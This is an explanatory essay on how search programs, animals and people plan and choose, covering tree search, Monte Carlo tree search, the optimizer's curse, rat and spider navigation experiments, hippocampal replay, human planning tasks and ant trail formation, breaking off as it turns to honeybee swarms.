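Looking ahead over several steps produces a tree. The present situation is the root, each possible action is a branch, and each branch divides again at the next step. With K options at each of N steps, there are K^N sequences, so 10 options and 6 steps give a million. A program that evaluated 1,000 sequences a second would need about 17 minutes for 6 steps and almost four months for 10.

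Pruning reduces the work by leaving out branches, some of which can be skipped safely because they cannot affect the choice. Suppose a chess program has found that one move guarantees it a position worth at least 3, and is now examining a second move. If the opponent has a reply that leaves the program with 2, the second move is worth at most 2, because a good opponent could choose that reply. The second move is therefore worse than the first, and the program can skip the other replies. This method, called alpha-beta pruning, gives the same answer as a full search. In a game with 10 options and 6 steps, it needs to evaluate only about 2,000 of the million final positions if the program examines the best moves first. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, used alpha-beta pruning.

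Other kinds of pruning risk discarding the best option. Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, point out that ignoring half the options at every step reduces the work by a factor of 2 for each step. With 6 steps, the million sequences become 15,625. But if each round of pruning has a 5 per cent chance of removing the best option, the best sequence survives all six rounds only about 74 per cent of the time. For example, a rule that drops any branch beginning with a loss would miss a plan that loses 7 units at first and gains 20 later.

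A program can also stop the search early and estimate the value of each position it has reached. With 10 options at each step, stopping after 3 steps leaves 1,000 positions to evaluate. The score of each sequence is the reward the model predicts along the way plus an estimate of the reward that comes afterwards. In 1950, Claude Shannon described a chess program of this kind that used a formula to evaluate positions. Kuperwajs and colleagues discuss a similar theory of human planning called "plan-until-habit", in which a person looks a few steps ahead and then relies on values learned from experience.

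An error in a frontier estimate can mislead the whole search, as the old value of 6 for junction A did in the maze. Searching deeper usually reduces the problem, and a search that reaches the end of every sequence doesn't need frontier estimates. But a deeper search depends more on the model.

The program also has to decide where to search next. Best-first search extends the sequence that currently looks best, then updates the values and chooses again. This concentrates effort on promising sequences, but one low estimate can cause the program to neglect a good sequence.

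### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search can evaluate options without a formula for judging unfinished positions. It plays out many simulated futures and uses the early results to decide where to look next. The program begins with the present situation as the root of the tree and repeats four steps until it runs out of time:

1. *Select.* The program starts at the root and follows the most urgent option at each position until it reaches one with an option it has not yet tried.
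2. *Expand.* It tries one of those options and adds the resulting position to the tree.
3. *Simulate or estimate.* It plays on from the new position to the end of the game, often with random moves, and records the result. It can use a learned estimate of the position as well as or instead of the simulation.
4. *Back up.* It adds the result to the averages of all the positions it passed through on the way down and increases their visit counts by one.

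The selection step has to balance two aims. The program should examine good options closely, but it should also check options that may have looked bad only because of a few unlucky simulations. Kocsis and Szepesvári's method, UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), selects the option with the highest value of

`X_j + 2C × √(2 ln n / n_j)`

where X_j is the average result of option j so far, n_j is the number of times the program has tried it, and n is the number of visits to the position where the choice arises. The second term is a bonus for options with few visits, and the constant C determines its size. Untried options count as infinitely urgent, so the program tries each one at least once.

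Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the program has visited a position 100 times. It has tried move A 70 times with an average of 0.6, move B 20 times with an average of 0.5, and move C 10 times with an average of 0.4. Kocsis and Szepesvári's proof sets the constant C to 1/√2 for results between 0 and 1, which gives totals of about 1.11, 1.46 and 1.76. The program therefore tries move C next, although it has the lowest average. If the simulation ends in a win, move C's average rises from 0.4 to 5/11, or about 0.45. If the constant C were 0.1, the totals would be about 0.67, 0.64 and 0.59, and the program would try move A again.

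In a two-player game, the program chooses the opponent's moves by how well they turn out for the opponent. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that, for problems with a fixed number of steps, the probability of choosing a wrong first move approaches zero as the number of simulations grows. They also tested UCT on 200 artificial games, each with 20 steps and 2 options per step. UCT found the correct move after examining about as many final positions as alpha-beta pruning. A simpler method, which sampled all moves equally often, stopped improving while its error rate was still significant.

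The proof doesn't guarantee a good choice after a limited number of simulations. Suppose a chess move allows 30 replies, one of which wins at once for the opponent while the other 29 lose. If the opponent replies at random, the move wins 97 per cent of the simulations, but a competent opponent will find the winning reply. As the tree grows, the program will find it too and try it more often, but this may take too long. Browne and colleagues report that UCT performs poorly in games with many such traps, which may partly explain why it has worked less well in chess than in Go.

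AlphaGo, the program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol, combined Monte Carlo tree search with neural networks. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, it used the networks both to suggest moves and to evaluate positions. The networks therefore improved the proposal of candidates as well as the scores.

### When the best score is a mistake

An option can get the highest score because it is good or because the evaluation overrated it. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that if people choose the option with the highest estimated value, they should expect it to be worth less than the estimate, even if the estimates are right on average. Suppose 100 routes are all worth 5, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The average score is then 5, but the highest is about 7.5, so an animal that takes the highest-scoring route gets about 2.5 less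 than the score predicted.

In this example, searching more routes increases the disappointment without finding a better route. If the routes' true quality also varies, with a standard deviation of 1, about half of the winner's lead over the average is real. With 10 routes, the winner scores about 2.2 above the average and is about 1.1 better. With 1,000 routes, it scores about 4.6 above the average and is about 2.3 better. Searching more routes then finds a better one, but also increases the overestimate. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) revised their figures for the expected disappointment but confirmed that it shrinks as the true values move further apart.

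Rare but very large errors can make further search harmful. Suppose quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and scores are perfect except that, on average, one candidate in a thousand scores 10 whatever its quality. Any false score is then almost certain to exceed all the true ones.

| Candidates searched | Chance that a false score wins | Average true quality of the winner |
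|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% | 0.0 |

A search through 10,000 candidates does no better here than picking one at random.

A world model can also produce errors of this kind. If the animal's map leaves out a ravine, any route across the ravine looks like a short cut, and the more routes the animal considers, the more likely it is to find one. Predicting the result again from the same map will repeat the error. Stored values can also spread overestimates through bootstrapping. If a junction offers ten turns that are all worth 5, and their stored values have errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest stored value will be about 6.5. The turn that leads to the junction will then tend to get too high a value as well.

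Monte Carlo tree search has a similar problem when it makes its final choice, because a move with few simulations can have the highest average by luck. Programs often choose the move with the most simulations instead. The Go program Erica continues searching if that move does not also have the highest average. Browne and colleagues report that this raised its win rate against GNU Go from 47 to 55 per cent.

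Another remedy is to move each score towards the average before choosing, and to move unreliable scores further. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a blog post with the same title as Smith and Winkler's paper, notes that their paper and a similar one published a year later both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This method uses the whole collection of options to help estimate each one. In a simple version,

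`adjusted score = m + k × (score − m)`

where m is the average value of the options and k is the proportion of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between them. Suppose the average is 5 and the real differences have a variance of 1. A score of 8 with an error variance of 3 has a k of 0.25 and becomes 5.75. A score of 7 with an error variance of 1 has a k of 0.5 and becomes 6, so the option with the lower original score wins. If all the scores are equally reliable, the adjustment leaves their order unchanged but gives a more realistic idea of what to expect.

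The adjustment works only if the system can estimate the size of its errors reasonably well. The simple version treats every score as equally reliable, which preserves their order, so it would still choose a candidate with a false score of 10. Testing the winner again with fresh evidence can catch such an error. For example, weighing the chosen rock a second time would reveal a mistyped entry.

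## Planning in animals and people

A programmer can list every move a chess program compared before it chose one, but nobody can do the same for a rat or a person. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe planning as inherently unobservable. Researchers mostly infer it by fitting a model of planning to people's choices and checking how well the model predicts them. Experimenters also look for situations in which stored values and a world model would lead to different choices. These experiments provide good evidence that rats and people use world models. The evidence that an animal imagines several courses of action and compares them before it acts is much weaker.

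### When a food turns bad

An outcome devaluation experiment tests whether an animal that has learned to press a lever for food still presses after the experimenter makes the food unattractive. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental responding following reinforcer devaluation*, gave rats one kind of pellet for pressing and another kind for free. They then made some rats ill after eating the pellet they had worked for, and others ill after eating the free one, so that each rat came to avoid that kind. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again but delivered no pellets.

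The rats that had learned to dislike the earned pellet pressed the lever less than the others. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone cannot explain the difference. The rats could not have discovered the change by trial, because pressing produced nothing during the test. A rat that relied on a stored value for pressing would have pressed as before, because it had not used the lever since the pellet became unpleasant. The rats must have combined two separately learned facts, that pressing produces this pellet and that this pellet is now bad.

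Another possible explanation is that the lever itself reminded the rats of the pellet and put them off. Dickinson, Campos and colleagues (1996), in *Bidirectional instrumental conditioning*, trained rats to push a single pole one way for one food and the other way for another. After the researchers devalued one of the foods, the rats pushed less in the direction that had earned it, although both pushes used the same pole. These rats apparently predicted what each push would produce. That requires a one-step world model, but not necessarily a comparison of the two pushes, because a rat could judge each one separately when it felt the urge to push that way.

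Longer training can remove the effect of devaluation. In *Variations in the sensitivity of instrumental responding to reinforcer devaluation*, Adams (1982) found that rats pressed less after devaluation if they had earned 100 pellets in training, but kept pressing if they had earned 500. Psychologists call this persistent pressing a habit. The rat seems to rely on a stored value or response that it no longer checks against what the food is worth.

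But the amount of training is not the only factor. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams (1983) found that rats remained sensitive to devaluation if the number of presses determined how much food they got, but became insensitive if food was available only at intervals, when pressing faster earned them little more. Colwill and Rescorla (1985) found that rats also remained sensitive after extensive training on actions that earned different foods. *Shifting the balance between goals and habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce habits in people through longer training. Practice can make an action habitual, but researchers cannot assume that a well-practised action is a habit.

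### Learning a maze before there is food in it

Tolman and Honzik (1930), in *Introduction and removal of reward, and maze performance in rats*, ran rats once a day through a maze with 14 choice points. One group always found food at the end and made fewer and fewer errors. Another never found food and improved only slightly. A third group found food for the first time on the eleventh day, and on the twelfth these rats made about as few errors as those that had always found it. Tolman concluded that the rats had already been learning the layout but had lacked a reason to use it, which psychologists call latent learning.

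Stored values can hardly explain such a sudden improvement. If a rat updated the value of each turn from the value of the next, as in bootstrapping, the food's effect would move back one turn per run and take about 14 runs to reach the first turn. If the rat instead credited the food to everything it had done on the eleventh day, it would also have credited its wrong turns.

Rats evidently learn about a maze even without a reward, but they could use this knowledge without imagining routes. With a successor representation, for example, the turns that usually led to the last box would score highest as soon as a rat found food there. The rats that never found food also improved a little, so leaving the maze or avoiding dead ends may have been a small reward.

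### The spider that looks before it walks

*Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders, often taking detours that put the prey out of sight. Cross and Jackson (2016), in *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators*, tested 15 species from the group that includes *Portia*. Each spider started on top of a tower, from which it could see two boxes, one with prey and one without. The boxes were too far away to jump to, and the tower stood on a platform in water, which these spiders avoid. Two roundabout walkways led from the platform, and only one ended at the prey.

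Once a spider had left the tower, it could no longer see the prey, and sometimes it had to walk past the start of the wrong walkway to reach the right one. All 15 species still chose the right walkway significantly more often than the wrong one, which they would not have done by taking the first walkway they came to. The spiders must have remembered something they saw from the tower and used it to choose, and Cross and Jackson argue that this memory was a genuine mental representation.

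It is less clear how much the spider has to work out on the tower. Tarsitano and Andrew (1999), in *Scanning and route selection in the jumping spider Portia labiata*, recorded where spiders looked before setting off. The spiders scanned unbroken routes more than routes with a gap. A few simple rules for moving the eyes could account for much of this. For example, a spider might follow a walkway with its eyes until it came to a gap, turn back, and then head for the near end of a walkway without a gap.

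Such a spider would still deliberate in Sourbut's sense, because it would reject one route and accept another before moving. But it would search the world with its eyes, as someone with a balance searches a pile of rocks, and would only need to remember where to start walking. Experimenters could test whether the spider can do more than this by hiding part of each walkway, so that it had to combine views from different places.

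### Pausing at the junction

A rat at a junction in a maze sometimes stops and turns its head towards one arm and then the other, perhaps several times, before choosing one. Psychologists in the 1930s named this vicarious trial and error, because the rat seemed to be trying out the arms mentally. Rats do it more while learning a task than when the route has become habitual, which fits the idea that they are comparing the arms. But a rat could also pause because two half-started turns are interfering with each other, or because it is looking and sniffing for clues.

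The hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory and navigation, contains place cells, each of which fires mainly when the animal is in a particular place. By recording many of these cells at once in a rat, researchers can estimate a position from their activity, and this sometimes differs from the rat's actual position. While the rat moves, the activity follows a rhythm called theta, at about eight cycles a second, and within a cycle the estimated position often runs ahead of the rat in what researchers call a theta sweep. When the rat is still, longer sequences of positions, called replay, can occur during brief bursts of activity known as sharp-wave ripples.

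Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, recorded from rats in mazes with T-shaped junctions. As a rat decided which way to go, the position estimated from its neural activity moved down one path and then the other. This position was ahead of the rat more often than behind it, which suggests that the activity represented possible routes more than the route just taken. Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, found that the activity alternated very regularly between two upcoming paths, at eight cycles a second with one path per cycle. In the two seconds before a rat reached a junction, the activity could therefore represent each path eight times.

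The alternating sweeps come closer than any other finding to showing two candidates in an animal's brain before it acts. They lack the promote step, though, because the estimated positions do not include how good each path is. Nakano, Barry and Clopath (2026), in *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences*, point out that the sweeps did not predict which arm the rat would choose. This would be true if a propose step supplied both arms to some other part of the brain, but also if the activity had nothing to do with the choice.

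### Sweeps to the left and right

The alternation also happens when there is nothing to decide. In *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025) recorded from 16 rats that were looking for scattered crumbs in an open box. They concentrated on the entorhinal cortex, which supplies the hippocampus with information about position. The sweeps averaged 22.5 centimetres in length and pointed about 24 degrees to the left or right of the direction the rat's head was facing. Three successive sweeps alternated sides about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent when the researchers shuffled the directions. Sweeps in the hippocampus usually pointed to the same side as those in the entorhinal cortex and came about 20 milliseconds later.

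On raised tracks, the sweeps ran over the edge into empty space where the rats had never been and could not go. They also kept alternating between left and right during REM sleep. Vollan and colleagues simulated an agent that aimed each sweep to overlap as little as possible with its earlier ones. It also settled into alternating between left and right, so alternating may be an efficient way to survey the surroundings, whatever the animal is trying to do.

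This rhythm could look like planning in a T-shaped maze because of how researchers estimate the position. The method can only return places where the rat has been, so it assigns a sweep through empty space to some part of the track. In Nakano and colleagues' simulation, a sweep covers 40 centimetres at 20 degrees to the rat's head, ending about 38 centimetres ahead of the rat and 14 centimetres to the left or right. If the rat is 38 centimetres from the junction, one sweep ends in the left arm and the next in the right arm. The simulated sweeps did not depend on the shape of the maze, but the standard analysis still produced sequences that ran up the stem and into alternate arms.

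Nakano and colleagues also analysed recordings of 287 cells from the hippocampus and 681 from the entorhinal region, which Vollan and colleagues had made in an M-shaped maze. The sweeps alternated at the junction where the rat had to choose. They also alternated when the rat was returning and the rules of the task fixed the correct turn, and at corners with only one way to go. In each case, activity in the entorhinal region came first, by roughly 30 to 40 milliseconds at the junction. Activity for the two arms also peaked before the rat reached the junction, as expected if the sweeps run straight ahead and eventually overshoot the arms. If the sweeps had followed the track, the activity should have been strongest at the junction.

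These recordings came from a single rat, so the result needs repeating. The cause of the alternation is also uncertain. *A systems model of alternating theta sweeps via firing rate adaptation* attributes it to cells that respond less just after being active, which would send the next sweep to the other side. Vollan and colleagues consider such a mechanism plausible, but think the brain may instead have a circuit that switches sides automatically, like those that control walking and breathing.

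### Sweeps towards a goal

Other experiments have found sweeps that depend on where the rat wants to go. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, analysed 137,651 sweeps from five rats in a maze made of platforms. Each rat had to reach a remembered goal by moving from platform to platform. At each step it waited until the experimenters raised two neighbouring platforms, then stepped onto one of them. The direct route was often unavailable, but the sweeps tended to point towards the goal even when the rat was facing or moving away from it. When the experimenters moved the goal, the sweeps in the four rats they tested pointed more towards the new goal than the old one.

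In the last five seconds of the wait, the sweeps also pointed more consistently towards the goal before correct choices than before mistakes. Rats made more mistakes when they were far from the goal, but the sweeps still differed in this way when the researchers compared choices made at similar distances. With only five rats, this result is less secure than the finding about direction.

A fixed left-right rhythm cannot explain why sweeps would point behind a rat that is moving away from its goal. But these sweeps don't look like a comparison of options either. During the wait, the rat did not yet know which two platforms it would be offered, and Yu and colleagues found no significant correlation between the direction of the sweeps and the direction the rat moved next. The sweeps behaved more like a compass needle pointing to the goal. Once the platforms came up, the rat could have compared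 them, or just chosen the one closest to the direction of the sweeps.

Nakano and colleagues propose a maze shaped like an F, in which both arms branch off to the right. If sweeps alternate between the two arms, a fixed left-right rhythm cannot be the cause. If they instead alternate between left and right, even though the left side is empty, the sweeps in T-shaped mazes are probably a by-product of the rhythm. Rats might still use the by-product, in which case they should find the F-shaped maze harder than a T-shaped one.

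### Replay before a journey

Replay can follow a much longer route than a theta sweep. In *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, Pfeiffer and Foster (2013) trained four rats in an arena two metres square with 36 small wells. A rat first had to find chocolate in an unpredictable well, and could then get more from a home well, whose location changed only between days. For the first 19 trials of each day, the rat set off for the home well from a different well each time, so it could not have memorised the whole route.

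The sequences that occurred while the rat was still lasted about a tenth of a second on average and covered between 40 centimetres and 2 metres. When the rat was away from home, they ended at the home well more often than anywhere else. They matched the path the rat was about to take better than the one it had just taken, even in the first 19 trials. They did not simply run in the direction the rat was facing. When the rat was about to go somewhere other than home, the sequences matched that path instead.

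The hippocampus can apparently put together a route that the rat has not yet taken. It is harder to tell whether the rat compared that route with others, because a sequence that matches the coming path could occur after the rat has chosen, and would then represent the chosen route rather than one of several candidates. The arena also had no barriers, so a route home could be little more than a line between two remembered places. Pfeiffer and Foster left open whether replay could find a good path around obstacles.

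*A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* examines recordings from rats in a similar task, in which the maze layout changed between sessions. It reports that replay resembled the simulated routes an artificial neural network generates before it moves. But the rats, unlike the people in the study, did not spend longer at the previous reward when the goal was further away. If they had planned the whole route before leaving, longer routes should have taken longer to plan.

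Some researchers have found no reliable link between replay and the next choice. Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues designed a task that encouraged replay just before rats chose from memory where to go (*Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan*, 2021). The rats tended to replay places where they had found a reward earlier and places they had not visited recently, wherever they went next. This would make sense if replay keeps old memories from fading, since a rat is most likely to lose memories it has not used for a while.

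*Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* describes four rats that learned to avoid maze arms where they received shocks. The vast majority of replay occurred at the main reward site, and only two rats had any just before they entered an arm. One of them twice replayed a shock arm and then took the safe one. The other had two pairs of replays, each of a shock arm and then the safe arm, as if it were considering both, although it had no choice of arm on those trials.

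Replay may serve both planning and memory, at different times. *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that people replayed possible future paths more before a choice when planning was more useful. After they had learned the result, and had no action to prepare, they replayed paths they had visited less in the recent past. A study that looked at only one of these moments could miss the other function. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* (Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry, 2018) also finds support for both roles, while *The content of hippocampal “replay”* (Pfeiffer, 2018) suggests that some replay may merely reflect how the cells were already connected.

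In people, replay moves from one step of a sequence to the next in 40 to 200 milliseconds. Kuperwajs and colleagues also describe a slower process that takes about 800 milliseconds per step and is probably closer to the conscious experience of planning. Researchers do not yet know whether the two processes serve different functions.

### The two-step task

*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) describes a task designed to separate stored values from planning in people. A participant chooses between two symbols, here called left and right. Left leads to screen A 70 per cent of the time and to screen B 30 per cent, and the odds are reversed for right. On either screen the participant chooses between two more symbols, and this choice may pay money. The chances of payment drift slowly, so the participant has to keep learning.

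Trials with a rare transition help show which strategy a participant is using. Suppose a participant chooses left, lands on screen B, which happens only 30% of the time after that choice, and wins. A participant who relies on stored values will choose left again, because left has just led to money and its value has risen. A participant with a world model will instead raise the value of screen B and favour right, which usually leads there. For example, if both screens had an estimated value of 0.4 and the win raises screen B to 0.7, left is worth 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.49 and right is worth 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.61.

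| Previous trial | Stored values favour | World model favours |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | Same first choice | Same first choice |
| Common transition, no win | Other first choice | Other first choice |
| Rare transition, win | Same first choice | Other first choice |
| Rare transition, no win | Other first choice | Same first choice |

The participants' choices lay between these patterns. They were more likely to repeat their first choice after a win, as expected if they relied on stored values, but this effect was stronger after a common transition, as expected if they used a world model. Daw and his co-authors concluded that people use a mixture of the two.

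Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed that some strategies can produce the pattern attributed to a world model without planning. A participant could follow four stored rules: after a win on screen A choose left, after no win on A choose right, after a win on B choose right, and after no win on B choose left. These rules reproduce the last column of the table exactly, but they are a policy, and the participant following them predicts nothing. The problem is especially serious in animal experiments, because animals often need enough training to learn such rules. An experimenter could test for the rules by telling a participant that left now usually leads to screen B. A planner would change strategy at once, while someone following the four rules would have to learn new ones.

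Feher da Silva and Hare (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, argued that people can appear to rely on stored values when they are planning with a mistaken idea of how the task works. When they gave participants fuller instructions, the behaviour looked almost entirely like planning. Choices in the standard task are therefore a poor measure of how much a person plans.

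Even a participant who uses a world model may not be comparing imagined courses of action at the moment of choice. Kuperwajs and colleagues note that simulation can also occur when a reward arrives or during rests between trials. Someone who worked out the implications of a win straight away could update the stored value of the right-hand option, then simply recall it on the next trial.

### How far ahead people look

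The two-step task requires very little look-ahead, so researchers use longer tasks to study how people handle a growing tree of options. In one such task, participants moved through a network of states, gaining or losing money at each step, and sometimes had to accept a large loss to reach a larger gain. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that people considered several branches but dropped unpromising ones, and divided the problem into smaller parts. In another task, participants traced a path through discs that scrolled down a touchscreen and earned more for larger discs. Their paths were consistent with planning several steps ahead. When the task became too demanding, they tended to look less far ahead or recalculate less often, but did not make each calculation less precise.

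Board games allow longer plans. In a version of four-in-a-row, two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to line up four wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, and the first five moves alone can be played in about 45 million ways, so nobody can examine every possibility. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) therefore built a model that plays as people might. It scores a position by counting useful patterns, such as three pieces in a row, and uses best-first search. It also discards weak branches, leaves out some patterns at random and adds noise to its scores.

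The researchers estimated how many moves ahead each player searched by fitting the model to that player's moves. Stronger players searched deeper and overlooked fewer patterns. This is good evidence that expertise involves more planning, but the search depth was inferred from the model rather than observed directly. Knowledge can also replace search. For example, three pieces in a row with both ends open usually guarantee a win, because the opponent can block only one end. A beginner has to look ahead to the block and the reply to see this, while an expert may recognise it immediately. If the model lacks a pattern that an expert knows, it may have to search deeper to predict the same move. Researchers have used neural networks to find features of human play that the model had missed, including a bias in opening moves and changes towards the end of the game.

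Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether chess experts search more or recognise more. In 1946, Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud while they chose a move and found no difference in search between stronger and weaker players. The stronger players were better at reconstructing positions from memory. In 1973, Chase and Simon found that players reconstructed legal positions better than scrambled ones, and inferred that players remember familiar groups of pieces, or chunks.

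Later experimenters tried to disrupt search while leaving recognition intact, by making players move quickly or count backwards while playing. This affected experts more than novices, which suggests that experts do depend on search. Some researchers who compared the two groups' search directly found a difference, and others did not. According to one compromise, novices become experts by searching more deeply, and experts become grandmasters by recognising patterns better. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that models still do not predict individual players' moves well, and that nobody yet has a step-by-step theory of how people plan in chess.

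## From evaluation to action: ant trails, bee swarms and brains

After comparing moves, a chess player has to play one, but an ant colony can send workers down two paths at once. Systems also differ in when they stop comparing. Ants shift traffic between paths as they walk, while a honeybee swarm looking for a nest stops comparing sites when enough scouts have gathered at one. A common theory of quick decisions in the brain also uses a threshold of this kind.

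### Turning scores into a choice

The simplest rule is to take the candidate with the highest score:

`choice = argmax_i V_i`

Another common rule, called softmax, chooses at random, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores:

`P_i = e^(βV_i) / Σ_j e^(βV_j)`

The number β determines how closely the choice follows the scores. For the animal that scores the stream 2, the ridge 5 and the wood 3, a β of 1 gives exponentials of about 7.4, 148.4 and 20.1, so the animal takes the stream 4 per cent of the time, the ridge 84 per cent and the wood 11 per cent. If β is 0, each route gets a third of the trips, and if β is 2, the ridge gets 98 per cent. With β at 1, the animal averages a score of about 4.6 a trip, instead of the 5 it would get by always taking the ridge, but it occasionally checks the other routes.

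This rule depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. If the animal instead divided its trips in proportion to the scores, the same addition would cut the ridge's share from 50 to 37.5 per cent. The units do matter, because if the animal measured food in units half the size, its scores would be 4, 10 and 6, and the ridge's share would rise from 84 to 98 per cent unless β was halved.

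An animal that picks one route at random each morning is still selecting, because it drops the others for that day. Over a hundred mornings, though, its trips spread across the routes as if it were reweighting them. A hundred ants that each pick once can produce the same spread in a single morning.

### The double bridge

Foraging ants of many species leave trails of chemicals called pheromones, and other ants tend to follow the stronger trail. The paths are candidates weighted by their pheromone, and the colony reweights them much as natural selection reweights variants. An ant at a fork can smell both trails, but it doesn't compare the paths' lengths or the food at their ends.

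Jean-Louis Deneubourg and colleagues gave a colony of Argentine ants a bridge to some food, with two branches of equal length. Dorigo, Di Caro and Gambardella (1999), in *Ant Algorithms for Discrete Optimization*, describe what happened. The ants used both branches at first, then a few more happened to take one of them, and eventually most of the traffic was on that branch. The probability that the next ant takes branch A fits the formula

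`P_A = (k + A)^n / ((k + A)^n + (k + B)^n)`

where A and B are the numbers of ants that have already used each branch. A larger k means that it takes more crossings before the trail has much effect, and a larger n makes the ants favour the stronger trail more sharply. Simulations agreed with the experiments when k was about 20 and n about 2. After 30 crossings of A and 10 of B, the next ant therefore takes A with probability 50² / (50² + 30²), or about 0.74.

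After 300 crossings of A and 100 of B, the probability that the next ant chooses A is 0.88. Branch A has had 75 per cent of the traffic so far and now attracts more than that, so its share grows. If n were 1, the probability would be only 0.73, and the colony would tend to settle on an uneven split instead of a single branch.

In *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*, Goss, Aron and Deneubourg (1989) made one branch longer than the other, and the colonies usually settled on the shorter one. Ants that take the short branch reach the food sooner, so when they turn back, the short branch has more pheromone on it than the long one. If 20 ants have arrived by the short branch before any have arrived by the long one, the formula gives the next ant an 80 per cent chance of returning by the short branch. The colony scores the paths by trying them and seeing how soon pheromone builds up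 on each, which Dorigo and colleagues call implicit evaluation.

The formula leaves out evaporation because an experiment lasts only about an hour. This simplification would work poorly for the black garden ant, *Lasius niger*, whose pheromone has an estimated mean lifetime of 47 minutes, according to *Modulation of trail laying in the ant Lasius niger*. If the pheromone decays at a constant rate, only about 28 per cent of a mark is left after an hour.

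### How a colony gets stuck

The feedback that lets a colony settle on one path can also commit it to the wrong one. *Modulation of trail laying in the ant Lasius niger* reports that ants returning from a strong sugar solution laid 43 per cent more trail marks than ants returning from a weak one. Suppose that such ants also follow Deneubourg's formula, and that by chance the first 30 go to the weak solution and the next 10 to the strong one. If each ant from the weak solution lays 1 unit of pheromone, the trails contain 30 and 14.3 units. The next ant has only a 32 per cent chance of going to the strong solution, so on average it adds 0.68 units to the worse trail and 0.46 to the better one. The gap therefore tends to grow, even though each ant returning from the strong solution lays more pheromone.

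A colony can also get stuck on a long path because a shorter one appears too late. In a 1997 review, Bonabeau, Theraulaz and colleagues explain that trail-following alone does not let ants switch to a short branch once they have heavily marked a long one. After 300 crossings of the long branch, the formula gives an ant a 0.4 per cent chance of trying the short one.

A *Lasius niger* ant halfway along the longer of two branches often detects that it is walking almost at right angles to the direction it needs, and turns back. Beckers, Deneubourg and Goss (1992), in *Trails and U-turns in the selection of a path by the ant*, compared mathematical models with laboratory experiments and found that these U-turns did much more to select the shorter path than trail-laying in both directions did. An ant that turns back is evaluating its current path against a remembered direction, but it doesn't compare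 two paths.

Argentine ants can give up an established trail too. *Ants evade harmful food by active abandonment* describes field experiments in which the ants built trails to a sugar solution. The researchers then replaced it with an equally palatable solution containing boric acid, which is toxic to ants, and the ants abandoned it. This is an easier problem than finding a better path, because ants that visit the bait come into contact with the poison, whereas ants on a trail get no sign of a short cut that none of them has tried.

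Programmers who imitate ants face the same problem, which they call premature convergence. In ant colony optimisation, simulated ants build solutions, such as tours of several cities, step by step and then add pheromone to the steps they used. They can add more for a better tour, so the program doesn't have to rely on shorter paths being finished sooner. To keep the search from settling too early, the program makes the ants' choices partly random and lets the pheromone evaporate. If 5 per cent evaporates in each round, a deposit keeps about 8 per cent of its strength after 50 rounds, so a lucky early tour loses its influence unless ants keep choosing it.

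### What a single ant does

Researchers fitted Deneubourg's formula to how traffic divides on a bridge, rather than to the movements of individual ants. Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012), in *Individual Rules for Trail Pattern Formation in Argentine Ants (Linepithema humile)*, note that the best value of n depends on the set-up, and that an experiment in a corridor gave 4 instead of 2. To find out what individuals do, they filmed Argentine ants exploring an empty arena and estimated the pheromone at each spot from the number of ants that had passed over it. The 12 trials gave about 600,000 observations.

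The ants turned towards the side with more pheromone, and the average angle was proportional to

`(L − R) / (L + R)`

where L and R are the amounts just ahead on the left and right. Psychologists call this kind of response Weber's law. An ant turns by the same amount for 30 units against 10 as for 300 against 100, whereas Deneubourg's formula gives different probabilities for the two cases. The ants responded to pheromone within about a centimetre and did not average it over time.

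Perna and colleagues show that even a proportional response can concentrate the traffic on one branch if the ants' movements contain some random error. The largest average turn was roughly 35 degrees, and single turns varied by about as much. With 30 units of pheromone on the left and 10 on the right, the average turn is about 17 degrees to the left. If five such turns, with independent errors, determine which branch the ant takes, it will go left about 87 per cent of the time, although the left side has only 75 per cent of the pheromone. Simulated ants that followed the proportional rule also formed trails. The formula therefore summarises the colony's choices well, but it is not evidence that an ant's nervous system computes squares.

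### How a swarm chooses a nest

In spring, a honeybee colony reproduces by splitting. The queen leaves with part of the colony, and scouts look for a new nest while the rest of the swarm waits. Bees can spread their foraging over several places, and Bonabeau and colleagues report that a colony offered two identical nectar sources at the same distance uses both equally. But a swarm has only one queen, so it must choose a single home.

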